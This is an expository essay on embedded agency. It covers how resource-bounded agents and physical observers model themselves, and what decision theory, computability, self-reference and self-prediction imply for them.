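# How resource-bounded agents model themselves, and why their models leave the observer outside the world

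## Agents, environments and models of oneself

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it takes for a system to hold beliefs, pursue goals and choose well. Most of its classical models place the decision-maker outside the world it acts on. But people, animals and computers are physical parts of the world they reason about, and they have limited time and memory. A decision-maker's complete model of its world would have to include the decision-maker and the model itself. Researchers call the resulting problems "embedded agency".

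*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the subject through two characters. The first, Alexei, plays a video game. He interacts with it only through a screen and a controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He is clever enough to hold in his head the whole of every game it might be, and he is uncertain only about which one he is playing. He never needs to think about himself, because he is not part of the game.

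Emmy lives inside the world that she wants to change. Her action is itself a fact about that world, and she will take only one, so it is hard to say what she is comparing when she weighs her options. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She can also alter herself, so she has to worry about whether a change will preserve her goals.

Demski and Garrabrant, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), call agents like Alexei dualistic; other writers call them Cartesian. An embedded agent such as Emmy has four marks:

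- it has no well-defined input and output channels;
- it is smaller than its environment;
- it can reason about itself and improve itself;
- it consists of parts similar to those of the environment.

These topics overlap. An agent can improve itself because it has parts. A world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it harder to separate what the agent does from what happens around it.

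### The interaction loop

Alexei's position has a standard formal version. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, divide time into steps. At each step the agent sends out an action. The environment, meaning everything that responds to the agent's actions, sends back a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Then the next step begins:

```
agent → action → environment → percept (observation, reward) → agent → next action → ...
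```

For a chess program, an action is a move and a percept is the opponent's reply, with a reward when the game ends.

The history is the record of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that takes the history and gives the next action, or a probability for each action. For most formal purposes, an agent is its policy. The agent's model assigns probabilities to the next percept, given the history and the action. An agent that does not know its environment starts from a prior, a set of weights over candidate environments, and predicts with the weighted average of their forecasts. Each percept then shifts weight toward the candidates that gave it a higher probability.

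Many of the theory's guarantees also require the prior to contain a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive weight to the process that actually generates the percepts. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, the part of Demski and Garrabrant's work that deals with modelling, lists several possible failures when this condition isn't met. Beliefs may swing back and forth forever, probabilities may be badly calibrated, and estimates of hidden quantities may be very inaccurate. Alexei meets the condition easily because he can hold every candidate game in his head, but Emmy may not have room for even one complete hypothesis.

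The loop also assumes that the environment has no information about the agent except through its actions, as Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. This is accurate for a chess program, but it is false for an agent that meets others running the same source code, and a poor fit for a distant space probe that has to check and repair itself. For such cases they add a hidden state to the model. It holds facts about the agent that the agent cannot access, and it may influence both actions and percepts. The agent then models itself through the probabilities that the model includes for its own future actions. An action is now evidence as well as a means to an end. For example, looking at cat pictures online is a way to procrastinate, and it may also be evidence of bad air in the room.

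### Causal and evidential decision theory

If an action is evidence about the world as well as a means of changing it, an agent can work out what to expect from it in two ways. Causal decision theory ranks actions by their expected effects, treating each action as an intervention on the world. Anything the action cannot affect, including the hidden state, keeps the probability it had before. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by what the agent would expect on learning that it had performed them. It treats an action as evidence about everything correlated with it, even things the action does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as a contrast between efficacy and auspiciousness.

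Write s for the hidden state, a for the action, e for the percept and u(e) for the percept's utility. Each theory picks the action that maximizes a sum over all s and e:

```
causal:      P(s)     × P(e | s, a) × u(e)
evidential:  P(s | a) × P(e | s, a) × u(e)
```

Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take that box alone, and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since the choice cannot change the contents and both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, since doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. If the predictor is equally accurate whichever way the agent chooses, evidential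 decision theory recommends this whenever that accuracy is above 50.05%.

Everitt and colleagues also give a case where the evidential verdict looks worse. A parasite causes unpleasant symptoms and makes its hosts fond of cats. Under evidential decision theory, a person should not pet a kitten, because petting is evidence of infection even though it does not cause it.

The formulas differ in a single factor, which depends on the agent's self-model. To get from P(s) to P(s | a), an agent needs P(a | s), its probabilities for its own action given s. Causal decision theory drops that term when the agent chooses. An agent that uses causal decision theory may be part of its world, but its choice still enters the calculation from outside, much as Alexei's button presses do.

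### What modelling oneself can mean

"Modelling oneself" can mean at least three things. An agent can hold a full description of itself, such as its source code. It can simulate itself, running that description forward in every detail and soon enough to use the result. Or it can hold a compressed model that leaves out most of the detail. Discussions of embedded agency sometimes fail to distinguish these. MIRI argues that modelling the environment in every detail would require a self-model as big as the whole agent, and concludes, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." This is too strong as a claim about source code, which an agent can hold in full.

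The simplest counterexample is a quine, a program that prints its own source code. The obvious way to write one fails. A program that contains its whole text in quotation marks must also contain the quotation marks and what is inside them, and so on without end. The way out, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe it, is to split the program into a piece of data and a set of instructions that use the data twice. In the programming language Python, one line is enough:

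```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The text between the quotation marks is a template for the whole line, with %r marking a gap. The instruction at the end fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, turns the doubled percent sign into a single one, and prints the result. The output is identical to the line above, character for character.

The trick also works for tasks other than printing. Stephen Kleene published the general result, his recursion theorem, in 1938. For any computable procedure f that turns programs into programs, there is a program e that behaves exactly like the program f(e). *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) points out that Kleene had in essence constructed a self-reproducing program before anyone had built a computer to run it. In practice, as *Fixed-point tile sets and their applications* (2009) explains, one can write a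 program as if its full text were already at hand. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, uses the theorem to get a complete self-description in a few lines. Let f turn any text y into a program that ignores its input and prints y. Then e behaves like f(e), which prints e, so e prints its own text.

A program can have its complete code, but a particular agent may not have it. Kleene proved that self-describing programs exist, but this does not help an agent that is already running without a copy of its own code. Svozil notes that no general method can recover a system's rules from its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues observe that a program built like a quine has to carry each of its functions twice, once as working code and once as description, which makes it longer. A machine that can read the memory where its program is stored avoids the duplication.

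The slogan is easier to defend when applied to the agent's momentary state. An agent's source code can stay fixed while its memory contents change at every step. The agent can't keep a full record of those contents in the same memory alongside anything else, because the record would have to be longer than itself.

Simulating oneself ahead of time fails for a similar reason. Suppose an agent takes N steps to reach a decision, and that along the way it simulates all N of them. The simulation takes at least one step for each step simulated, and the agent needs at least one more to use the result, so N would have to be at least N + 1. Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that simulates its own code for a fixed number of steps, but such a program does not get ahead of itself by doing so. (An agent that does the opposite of whatever it predicts raises a separate difficulty,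 which a faster machine would not remove.)

The same question comes up for whole universes. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) argues that no computer can exactly simulate the universe that contains it, because the simulated computer would have to run a simulation too, and so on forever. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proves that such a simulation is possible despite this regress if a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) could calculate the universe's future and the universe contains a universal computer with expandable memory. Wolpert does not claim that our universe meets both conditions. When both are met, Kleene's theorem yields a program that takes in the initial state of the computer's surroundings and outputs the state of the whole universe, including the computer, at a chosen later time.

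The output always arrives after the chosen time. If the computer had finished by then and kept the result, its state would have to encode both itself and the state of its surroundings, which no finite string is long enough to do. In one of Wolpert's examples, a computer only counts until the chosen time. It then calculates the state its surroundings were in at that time and adds its own, which it can work out because it was only counting. Wolpert concedes that this is a mild form of cheating, though it meets the definition. An agent could in principle work out by Thursday exactly what state it and its world were in on Tuesday, but it could not have used the answer on Tuesday.

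An agent that wants to foresee its own behaviour in a complicated world therefore seems to need a compressed model. The model may leave out detail, representing tables and chairs, or habits and moods, instead of atoms. It may also be exact, but with its consequences only partly worked out. MIRI points out that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the initial conditions and still be able to infer their consequences only roughly. Uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows is called logical uncertainty, and an agent with its own source code has a lot of it. No general procedure can determine from a program's text whether the program will ever stop, so, as Svozil stresses, a complete description of itself does not let an agent predict all of its own behaviour.

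### Limits on computation

An agent is resource-bounded if its time, memory or description length is limited. Time is the number of steps it can take before it must act, and memory is how much it can store at once. The usual measure of description length is algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) applies this measure to embedded agents. In the paper, the environment is a computation that also runs the agent's computation, and a string recording the agent's inputs and outputs characterizes what the agent can do.

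Russell and Subramanian argue in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments, because choosing takes computation and computation takes time. They propose asking instead which program does as well as possible with given computational resources. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) starts from Herbert Simon's concept of bounded rationality and similarly suggests judging a decision by the information, time and resources the agent had when it decided.

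Much of the theory covers only what a program could do with unlimited time and memory. Three levels of Leike and Hutter's classification matter most.

A quantity is computable if a program can calculate it to any chosen accuracy and then stop. For example, the probability of getting a particular run of heads and tails from a fair coin is computable.

A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it ever more closely from below, even if there is no way to compute how large the remaining error is. The standard example is Solomonoff's prior, the probability that a universal computer running a program of random bits will produce output that starts with the given data. One can approximate it by running all programs side by side and adding a program's weight, which halves with each extra bit of length, to the total whenever its output matches. The total may still rise, because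 a program that has printed nothing so far may print the data later.

A quantity is limit-computable if a program can produce estimates that converge to it, even if they rise and fall along the way. Solomonoff induction, which predicts with this prior, is limit-computable. The probability it gives the next symbol is a ratio of two values of the prior. The estimates of both values can only rise, but their ratio can rise or fall.

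Leike and Hutter regard limit-computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal agent, because it is the highest level an ordinary computer can approximate. Anything above it needs an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can answer.

Anyone who defines a formal agent has to decide where its model places the observer, and these levels bear on that decision. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, has to be outside the world it models, because it is uncomputable and the environments it considers are computable. Such an agent's model cannot represent damage to the agent's own hardware or a copy of the agent across the room. An agent whose model includes it has to hold beliefs about its own actions while it is still choosing among them. We can therefore ask where the model places the observer, and what problems this causes, for a physicist measuring the universe, a person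 making a decision or a program predicting its own output.

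## A physical observer that tries to learn about its own world

Physicists usually describe the world the way Alexei sees his games, from outside and without disturbing it. Svozil (2009), in *Time generated by intrinsic observers*, calls an observer in this position extrinsic. An intrinsic observer is an inseparable part of the system it observes. Svozil argues that one consequence of this difference is complementarity, where learning one property of a system rules out learning another. Complementarity is best known from quantum mechanics, but intrinsic observers can encounter it even in a world with deterministic laws. The idea of an intrinsic observer is old. According to *Computational universes*, Boskovich pointed out around 1755 that observers inside a system could not notice a change in the size of the whole system.

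An epistemic horizon is a limit on what an observer inside a system can learn about it. *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves, 2024) lists several possible sources, including chaos, limited computing power, logical paradox and the laws of nature. The laws of nature would impose an extreme limit if two kinds of matter never interacted, because an observer made of one could learn nothing about the other.

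### Observers made of particles

In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) study observers in a deliberately simple world they call nomic toy theory ("nomic" means "to do with laws"). Everything in this world, including the observers, is made of classical particles with a position and a momentum, and the laws are deterministic. An observer learns about an object by interacting with it, which correlates the observer's state with the object's.

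The manifest variable is the part of the observer's state that counts as its record. For a pointer on a dial, this might be the needle's position but not its momentum. The record may cover none of the observer's state, half of it (the positions, say) or all of it. In this model, "knowing" a property means only that the record rules out every other possibility.

What the observer can learn from its record may also depend on what it knew beforehand. For example, a needle's final position may mean little to someone who doesn't know where it started. The model therefore includes a ready state, the range of states the particles used for the measurement may be in at the start. Here too the observer may know nothing, half or everything.

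Gonda and colleagues distinguish three kinds of learning:

- retrodiction, which is learning about the object's state before the interaction;
- prediction, which is learning about its state afterwards;
- repeatable measurement, which reveals something that was true of the object before and is still true afterwards, so that an identical second measurement would give the same result.

### A three-valued example

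They illustrate this with particles whose position and momentum can each be only 0, 1 or 2, so each particle has nine possible states. Arithmetic wraps around, so 2 + 1 = 0 and 0 − 1 = 2.

The object has an unknown position q and an unknown momentum p. The observer starts at position 0 with an unknown momentum y, and its record is its own position at the end. In their example, the record reveals the object's old position and its new momentum. Here is an interaction that has this effect, with each particle written as (position, momentum):

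```
            object          observer
before      (q, p)          (0, y)
after       (y − p, q)      (q, y)
```

Suppose the object starts at position 2 with momentum 1. The observer ends up at position 2, so it can infer that the object's position was 2. It can't infer the old momentum, because p doesn't affect the record. It can infer that the object's momentum is now 2, because the interaction turned the old position into the new momentum. The object's new position is y − 1, which is 2, 0 or 1 depending on y, so the observer knows nothing about it.

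This measurement is not repeatable. A second observer who did the same thing would record the object's new position, which is unrelated to the old one. A repeatable measurement of position has to leave the position alone, as in an interaction that Fankhauser and colleagues work out:

```
            object          observer
before      (q, p)          (0, y)
after       (q, p − y)      (q, y)
```

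The record shows q, and the object's position is still q. But the object's momentum has changed by y, the observer's own momentum, which the observer does not know.

### How much such observers can learn

The record, the ready state and the kind of learning each have three options, which gives 27 cases. In nine of them, the record is empty and the observer learns nothing. The results for the other 18 are as follows.

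| Share of the observer's own state in its record | What it knows about the ready state | Most it can learn about the past | Most it can learn about the future | Most it can learn repeatably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| half | nothing | half | nothing | nothing |
| half | half | half | half | half |
| half | everything | everything | everything | everything |
| all | nothing | everything | nothing | nothing |
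| all | half | everything | everything | half |
| all | everything | everything | everything | everything |

"Half" here means that the observer can learn only quantities whose Poisson brackets with one another are all zero. In classical mechanics, any two quantities have a Poisson bracket. It is 1 for a particle's position and its own momentum, and 0 for the positions of two particles. For a single particle, the observer could learn the position, the momentum or their sum, but only one of these. For n particles, it can learn at most n independent quantities out of 2n.

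The physicist Robert Spekkens had already built a toy theory on a limit of this kind, the knowledge-balance principle. Under this principle, when an observer knows as much as it can about a system's state, the knowledge it has equals the knowledge it lacks. The toy theory reproduces a large part of quantum behaviour. Spekkens assumed the principle, whereas Gonda and colleagues derive it from the laws and the observer's resources.

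Prediction is never easier than retrodiction in this world, and sometimes it is much harder. An observer whose record covers its whole state, but who knows nothing about its ready state, can swap states with the object. It then has the object's old state in full, but the object is now in the unknown ready state. To predict something, the observer needs the same information in both its own record and the object, while retrodiction requires it only in the record.

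In any theory with reversible dynamics, an observer with no initial information cannot make predictions. If every joint state of the observer and the object is possible before they interact, every joint state is still possible afterwards, so any record the observer holds is compatible with any state of the object.

The fifth row of the table contains Theorem 3.8, which Gonda and colleagues consider the most important result. An observer with a complete record and half the initial information can learn at most half of the object's variables. Their tables restrict this result to repeatable measurement, but the abstract omits this restriction. The same observer can retrodict and predict everything.

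### Why access to one's whole state is not enough

In 2024 the same three researchers had linked the limit to the observer's ignorance of itself. If the observer knew its own momentum, it could correct for the change it causes in the object. But measuring that momentum with another particle would shift the observer's position by an amount that depends on the new particle's unknown momentum. The observer would then need yet another particle to measure that momentum, and so on without end.

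Theorem 3.8 shows that the limit holds even when the observer knows its own state. In the repeatable measurement, an observer with access to its whole final state, (q, y), knows how much it changed the object's momentum. But it still knows neither the old momentum p nor the new one, p − y, because its final state does not depend on p.

No other repeatable measurement does better, and the reason fits in a few lines. Suppose that one reveals two quantities, A and B. Afterwards the object still carries A and the observer's record carries B. Either may be offset by an amount, f or g, that comes from the ready state. These offsets can depend only on what the observer knew in advance, or the measurement would be unreliable. The object and the observer are separate systems, so the bracket between a quantity of one and a quantity of the other is zero, and the laws preserve brackets. Therefore:

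```
{A + f, B + g} = {A, B} + {f, g} = 0
```

If the observer knows only the initial positions of the ready particles, f and g depend only on positions, and {f, g} is zero. So {A, B} must be zero too, and A and B can't be the position and momentum of the same particle. If the observer also knows the initial momenta, {f, g} can cancel {A, B}, and the limit disappears.

An observer that gives up repeatability can learn far more with the same resources. Gonda and colleagues construct an interaction in which the unknown momenta of the ready particles disturb the object and also enter the record. An observer with access to its whole state can then allow for the disturbance and work out the object's complete state before and after the measurement. The two states differ, so an identical second measurement would give a different result. Theorem 3.8 therefore limits only what an observer can learn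 about something without changing it.

Observers with only half a record can also get a complete description, but only of a past moment. In an example from Fankhauser and colleagues, one particle records the object's momentum and shifts its position, and then another records the new position and shifts the momentum. Together the two records give the object's exact state between the measurements, but not before the first or after the second.

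These observers are inside their world, but the model leaves part of them outside it. Gonda and colleagues assume that the observer knows which interaction took place and which initial states were possible, but this knowledge need not be recorded in its physical state. The model also does not cover the observer's choice of measurement.

The ready state has to come from outside as well, because no process in the theory can turn an unrestricted state into a restricted one. In 2024 the researchers suggested that an observer could measure only when its own position was right. They have since withdrawn this argument, because making the measurement depend on the observer's position would itself be a physical process, which the laws may forbid. They now suggest that the information might come from a low-entropy beginning of the universe, but they leave the question largely open.

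### An observer smaller than the whole

Thomas Breuer argued in 1995 that an observer cannot distinguish all the states of a system that contains it. This needs much less physics than the particle model. As *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) presents the argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. Whatever the observer finds out about the whole system must show up in the observer's own state.
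2. The state of the whole fixes the state of the observer, which is a part of it.
3. The observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole, so at least two states of the whole contain the observer in exactly the same state.
4. The observer cannot tell those two apart.

The argument depends mainly on the third step. With three-valued particles, an observer and an object, each made of one particle, have 81 joint states, but the observer alone has nine, so each of its states is compatible with nine joint states. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* accepts the theorem for both classical and quantum measurements, though it disputes one of Breuer's further conclusions about quantum mechanics.

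The particle model seems to contain a counterexample. An observer with access to its whole state and half the initial information can predict the object's complete state, and it then knows the joint state of the object and itself. For a one-particle object, the observer has two particles. The three particles have 729 joint states and the observer has 81, so by Breuer's reasoning the observer should confuse many of the joint states. But because the observer knew the initial positions of its own two particles, only 81 joint states can occur after the interaction, and the observer's own state is different in each.

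Breuer's conclusion holds when every state of the whole is possible. An observer that can rule out enough states in advance may be able to distinguish the rest. But an observer in a world much larger than itself would have to rule out almost every state.

### Limits that come from self-reference

Other researchers derive horizons from logic, whatever the laws of physics are. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) starts from the set of all histories of the universe that the laws allow. An inference device is a pair of functions on these histories. One gives the device's setup, and the other gives its final yes-or-no answer. The device infers a quantity if, for every question of the form "Does the quantity have this value?", some setup guarantees the right answer in every history that contains that setup. The definition covers observation, prediction and memory.

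Every device has a yes-or-no question whose answer it cannot infer. The simplest is whether its own answer will be "no". Either answer would be wrong. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) describes such proofs as extensions of Epimenides' paradox, the ancient puzzle of the Cretan who says that all Cretans are liars.

Wolpert gives a version about the future of the universe. Suppose a computer in a deterministic universe gives its answer at noon. Take every state the universe could be in at noon with "yes" on the computer's screen, and use the laws of physics to work out the state each one leads to at one o'clock. The computer is asked whether the universe will be outside this set of later states at one o'clock. If it answers "yes", the universe will be inside the set, and if it answers "no", the universe will be outside, so either answer is wrong.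 More computing power doesn't help, and neither does giving the computer the right answer in advance. Wolpert concludes that, in this limited sense, Laplace was wrong to think that someone with enough knowledge of the present could predict the future without error.

Wolpert also points out that the limits often don't matter, because people usually care about particular quantities, and for any given quantity there is a possible device that infers it. He defines the information in a device as what a scientist outside the device could infer from it. But the scientist's brain is part of the universe, so the scientist's questions and answers are also functions of the universe's history.

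Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, applies similar reasoning to an observer that checks its own reliability. Suppose the observer could always tell whether it was observing some property of itself perfectly. Aerts requires that such an observer can also be in a state where it gives the opposite answers. In that state it would report that its observation was not perfect. If the report were correct, the observation would have been perfect, and the answer should have been "yes". So no observer can observe its own state perfectly. The proof depends on the requirement about opposite answers, which Aerts defends by arguing that an observation means nothing if the result would have been the same either way.

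Szangolies (2018), in *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, tries to explain quantum uncertainty in this way. Several attempts to rebuild quantum theory from simple principles assume that an observer can have only a finite amount of information about a system but can always obtain new information. Both assumptions can hold if new information makes some of the old information out of date.

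Szangolies tries to trace both assumptions to undecidability, the existence of questions that a given set of rules cannot settle. The main tool is Lawvere's fixed-point theorem, a general result about self-reference that also covers Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Turing's halting problem. Szangolies uses it to argue that no description of a system's state is enough to deduce the outcomes of all further experiments. In a related argument about information, Szangolies concludes that an observer can determine the state only to a finite accuracy.

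Szangolies claims only that something similar to Gödel's theorem may happen in physics, not that the theorem itself causes quantum uncertainty. Any such argument is weakest where it moves from mathematics to physical measurement. One can always define a function that disagrees with every entry in a list of predictions, but claiming that someone could measure it requires a further physical assumption. In the particle model, the laws determine which quantities an observer can measure, and self-reference is not involved.

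### How far the limits reach

The knowledge-balance limit depends on the laws of the particle world, which are those of classical mechanics for a restricted class of forces, or for small fluctuations under more general forces. The limit would not exist if the laws allowed an observer to copy any state. Breuer's theorem requires only that the observer be a proper part of the whole and that enough states of the whole be possible. Wolpert's result holds under any laws, but it guarantees only that each device fails on some question, and the proof uses a question about the device's own answer.

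All of these results define knowledge as certainty, so many useful models that fall short of certainty remain possible. In a version of the particle world with continuous positions and momenta, an observer that knew its own momentum to within a small range would know the change it causes in the object to within the same range. Aerts accepts that real observers can observe many properties correctly with high probability. An observer that represents only its habits or its approximate position does not need to distinguish all the states that Breuer's theorem shows it cannot distinguish. Wolpert's example sets a stricter limit, because a device that predicts whether its own answer will be "no" is wrong every time. An agent that predicts its own decisions can face a version of this problem.

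A second observer can sometimes do better. A different device can infer what the first one's answer will be, but there is then another question whose answer it can't infer. Aerts likewise allows that a second observer could confirm that the first observes perfectly, though the second could not confirm this about itself. Gonda and colleagues have so far modelled only single observers and leave open how several could compare and combine their records.

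An outside observer could distinguish states that Breuer's observer confuses. But it has to interact with the system to do so, which makes it part of a larger whole to which the same argument applies. *Physical unknowables* goes further and calls the line between observer and object purely conventional when information passes both ways.

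## A deliberating agent that tries to predict its own choice

Wolpert's device is always wrong when it has to predict whether its own answer will be "no". An agent that reads a forecast of its own choice can end up in a similar position. Suppose a deterministic agent comes to a fork in the road and will go either left or right. Before it chooses, it reads a forecast that names one of the two. Its program settles what it does after each forecast, which leaves four possible agents:

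| What it does after reading "left" | What it does after reading "right" | Forecasts that would come true |
|---|---|---|
| goes left | goes left | "left" |
| goes right | goes right | "right" |
| goes left | goes right | either |
| goes right | goes left | neither |

This is the simplest diagonal argument against self-prediction. The agent in the last row does the opposite of whatever it reads, so no forecast it reads can be right. More information would not help the forecaster, who may already know the agent's whole program. (Breuer's theorem is different, because it concerns states of the world that an observer cannot tell apart.)

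Stating the forecast as a probability doesn't help either. Suppose the agent goes right if the forecast gives "left" a probability of at least 50%, and goes left otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points. An agent that can randomize is easier to forecast. If it goes left with probability 1 − p after reading a forecast that gives "left" probability p, a forecast of 50% is correct.

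The problem also disappears if the forecast stays hidden from the agent. Someone who knows the contrary agent's program can show it a card marked "left", write "right" in a sealed envelope, and be correct. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that we cannot always predict a free agent, even if we have full information about it and it never chooses at random. The contrary agent is an example only when it learns the prediction. An agent that forecasts its own choice cannot hide the forecast from itself, unless the part that chooses has no access to the forecast.

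The agent in the third row has no wish to defy the forecast, and it raises the opposite problem. Either forecast would make itself true, so the forecaster can't find out which is correct by checking what the agent would do on reading it. A comment on the forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* gives self-confidence as an imperfect example. People who believe they can improve may work at it and improve, while people who believe they can't may never try. (Agents that act on what they can prove have a related problem with spurious proofs about their own actions.)

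None of this requires free will in any strong sense. A program of two lines can read a word and print the opposite one.

### Popper, MacKay and Lloyd

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even a machine obeying classical physics could not fully predict its own future. To do so it would need complete and current information about itself, but it changes while it gathers and records that information. *Physical unknowables* recalls Popper's comparison with Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who takes far longer to write about each part of his life than he took to live it, and so falls further behind as he writes.

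This is a limit on what a machine can predict about itself from the inside. Popper called it a form of indeterminism, but the laws governing the machine may still determine everything it does. The argument is also about complete predictions, and an agent that only wants to know whether it will go left or right does not need one.

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, argued in 1960 that I would not necessarily be right to believe a correct prediction of my choice. Suppose my brain is a machine and an observer calculates what I will do. The calculation applies to my brain in a state where I don't believe the prediction. Believing it would change my brain's state, and the prediction might no longer follow. The observer could look for a prediction that would be correct if I believed it, but its truth might then depend on my believing it, in which case I would make no mistake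 by rejecting it. MacKay concluded that the outcome is logically indeterminate for me until I decide, even if it is certain to the observer.

MacKay's argument works well for a complete description of my brain, which has to change when my beliefs change, but less well for the choice itself. The agent in the first row of the table goes left whatever it reads, so it would be right to believe "left" and wrong to reject it. The argument therefore applies only to choices that depend on what the chooser believes about them. It also doesn't address the main dispute about free will. People who think determinism rules out free will usually object that I could not have done otherwise.

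The physicist Seth Lloyd added a result about time in *A Turing test for free will* (2013). He treats a decider as a Turing machine that takes a description of a problem and answers yes or no, or never answers. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) calls this an idealization. Lloyd justifies it by assuming that deciders obey the laws of physics and that a computer can simulate those laws.

If there is no deadline, Turing's halting theorem already means that no program can foresee every decision. Real deciders do have deadlines, so Lloyd also considers deciders that must answer within a time limit T, where silence counts as "no". (T depends on the length of the decider's program and of the problem.) The proof uses a method that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965:

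1. Number all the deciders and all the problems, and make a table with a row for each decider and a column for each problem. Each entry is the decider's answer within the time limit.
2. Suppose a general forecasting method could work out any entry within the limit.
3. Build a new decider, g. Given problem number k, it forecasts what decider number k would answer to that problem, and gives the opposite answer.
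4. Since g also finishes within the limit, it has its own row in the table. But when it faces the problem that has its own number, it must give the opposite of its own answer.

This contradiction shows that any general method for forecasting decisions must sometimes take longer than the time limit T. The contradiction occurs on the diagonal of the table, which is why such proofs are called diagonal arguments. The method can still finish, because Hartmanis and Stearns showed that g's answers can be computed in time proportional to T squared.

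Lloyd concludes that deciders cannot in general know their decisions in advance without a process at least as long as deciding. His proof guarantees only that each general method of prediction is too slow for some decisions, and a method built for one decider can be much faster. For example, if a program counts to a million and then always answers "yes", anyone who has read it knows the answer before it finishes counting. Lloyd also writes that predicting a decision takes at least as much effort on average as making it, but a proof about the worst case doesn't establish that. In a counterexample from his own life, he would study the menu at a Santa Fe restaurant at length, feeling that anything was possible, while his wife always knew he would order the same half plate of chile rellenos.

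Approximate forecasts are possible too. Lloyd notes that any forecasting algorithm must sometimes fail, but that better ones can fail less and less often.

Lloyd does not claim to have settled whether people have free will. A compatibilist, who thinks free will is possible in a deterministic world, can take his results as support for a central feature of free will. An incompatibilist can take them to explain why people have the illusion that their decisions are open. Lloyd expects the same impression in any decider that can simulate itself and others but cannot foresee its own decisions. A thermostat is too simple to model itself, so it doesn't qualify, but a computer's operating system might. He also says that a decision stays open to the decider even if a neuroscientist watching the decider's brain predicts it correctly without revealing the prediction.

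### Whether deliberation crowds out prediction

An agent that can't be certain of its choice might still give each option a probability. Some philosophers think it shouldn't do even that while making up its mind. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction.

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, gives two arguments against assigning probabilities to the acts an agent is choosing between. One is that these probabilities have no use. To choose, an agent needs to know what each act would lead to and how much it would like the results. It then picks the act it likes best, however probable that act is. Spohn accepts remarks such as "It's very unlikely that I'll wear shorts outdoors next winter", but takes them to be about circumstances. He reads this one as saying that the speaker is unlikely to face a situation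 in which wearing shorts would be best.

The other argument concerns a standard way to measure someone's probability for an event, which is to find the odds at which they will bet on it. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, illustrates why Spohn thinks this fails for one's own acts. Suppose an agent prefers B to A by 4 units of value, and someone offers it a bet on its doing A. If the bet costs 10 and pays 15, the agent gains 5 by taking it and doing A, which makes A the better option. If the bet costs 4 and pays 6, the gain is only 2, so the agent should refuse and do B. The price is two-thirds of the payout in both cases, so someone betting on the weather would treat the two offers alike. The agent's response shows how much it prefers B, but not how likely it thinks A is.

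Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, combines the bet and the act into a single choice. Suppose that A is worth 10 and B is worth 6, and that a bet paying 1 if the agent does A costs 0.99. The agent has four options:

| | Take the bet | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Do A | 10.01 | 10 |
| Do B | 5.01 | 6 |

Taking the bet and doing A is best at any price below 1. If the highest acceptable price measures the agent's probability, the agent must be certain that it will do A. But Levi also holds that an option must be a serious possibility for the agent, so an agent that is certain it will do A no longer has B as an option. If agents assigned probabilities to their options, then, the options they judged worse would stop being options, and rules of rational choice would have nothing to exclude. Levi avoids this result by giving up the probabilities. He thinks they are useless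 because an agent can't use them to work out expected values while it deliberates, but he doesn't think having them is contradictory.

The ban also covers other events that the agent believes are tied to its choice. Alan Hájek, a critic of the view, imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq while believing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any probability he assigns to her worrying is also his probability of going to Iraq, so under the ban he can't assign one to her worrying either.

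#### Replies about betting

Rabinowicz accepts that betting odds can't measure an agent's probabilities for its current options, because offering a bet changes the agent's reasons and therefore the probabilities. He concludes that this method fails, but not that the agent has no such probabilities. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), makes the same point using sleep as an example. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he could win a million dollars by doing so.

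Rabinowicz also objects that an agent may be willing to take a bet and do A together without being willing to take the bet on its own. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate while unsure of changing lanes. Levi replies that his agent has no such doubts because it is choosing the bet and the act together. He adds that someone who wonders whether the act will follow is not treating it as under their control.

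Rabinowicz then describes an arrangement that could in principle measure the probabilities. The agent commits itself to a bet that costs C and pays S if it does A, with no idea whether it will have to buy the bet or sell it. If the agent's probability for A is P, buying is worth P × S − C and selling is worth C − P × S. An agent that judges by the worse case accepts only if neither value is negative, which requires P = C/S. The commitment gives the agent no extra reason to do A or to avoid it, so it doesn't change the probability. Rabinowicz admits that an agent would rarely be completely ignorant of which side of the bet it will take.

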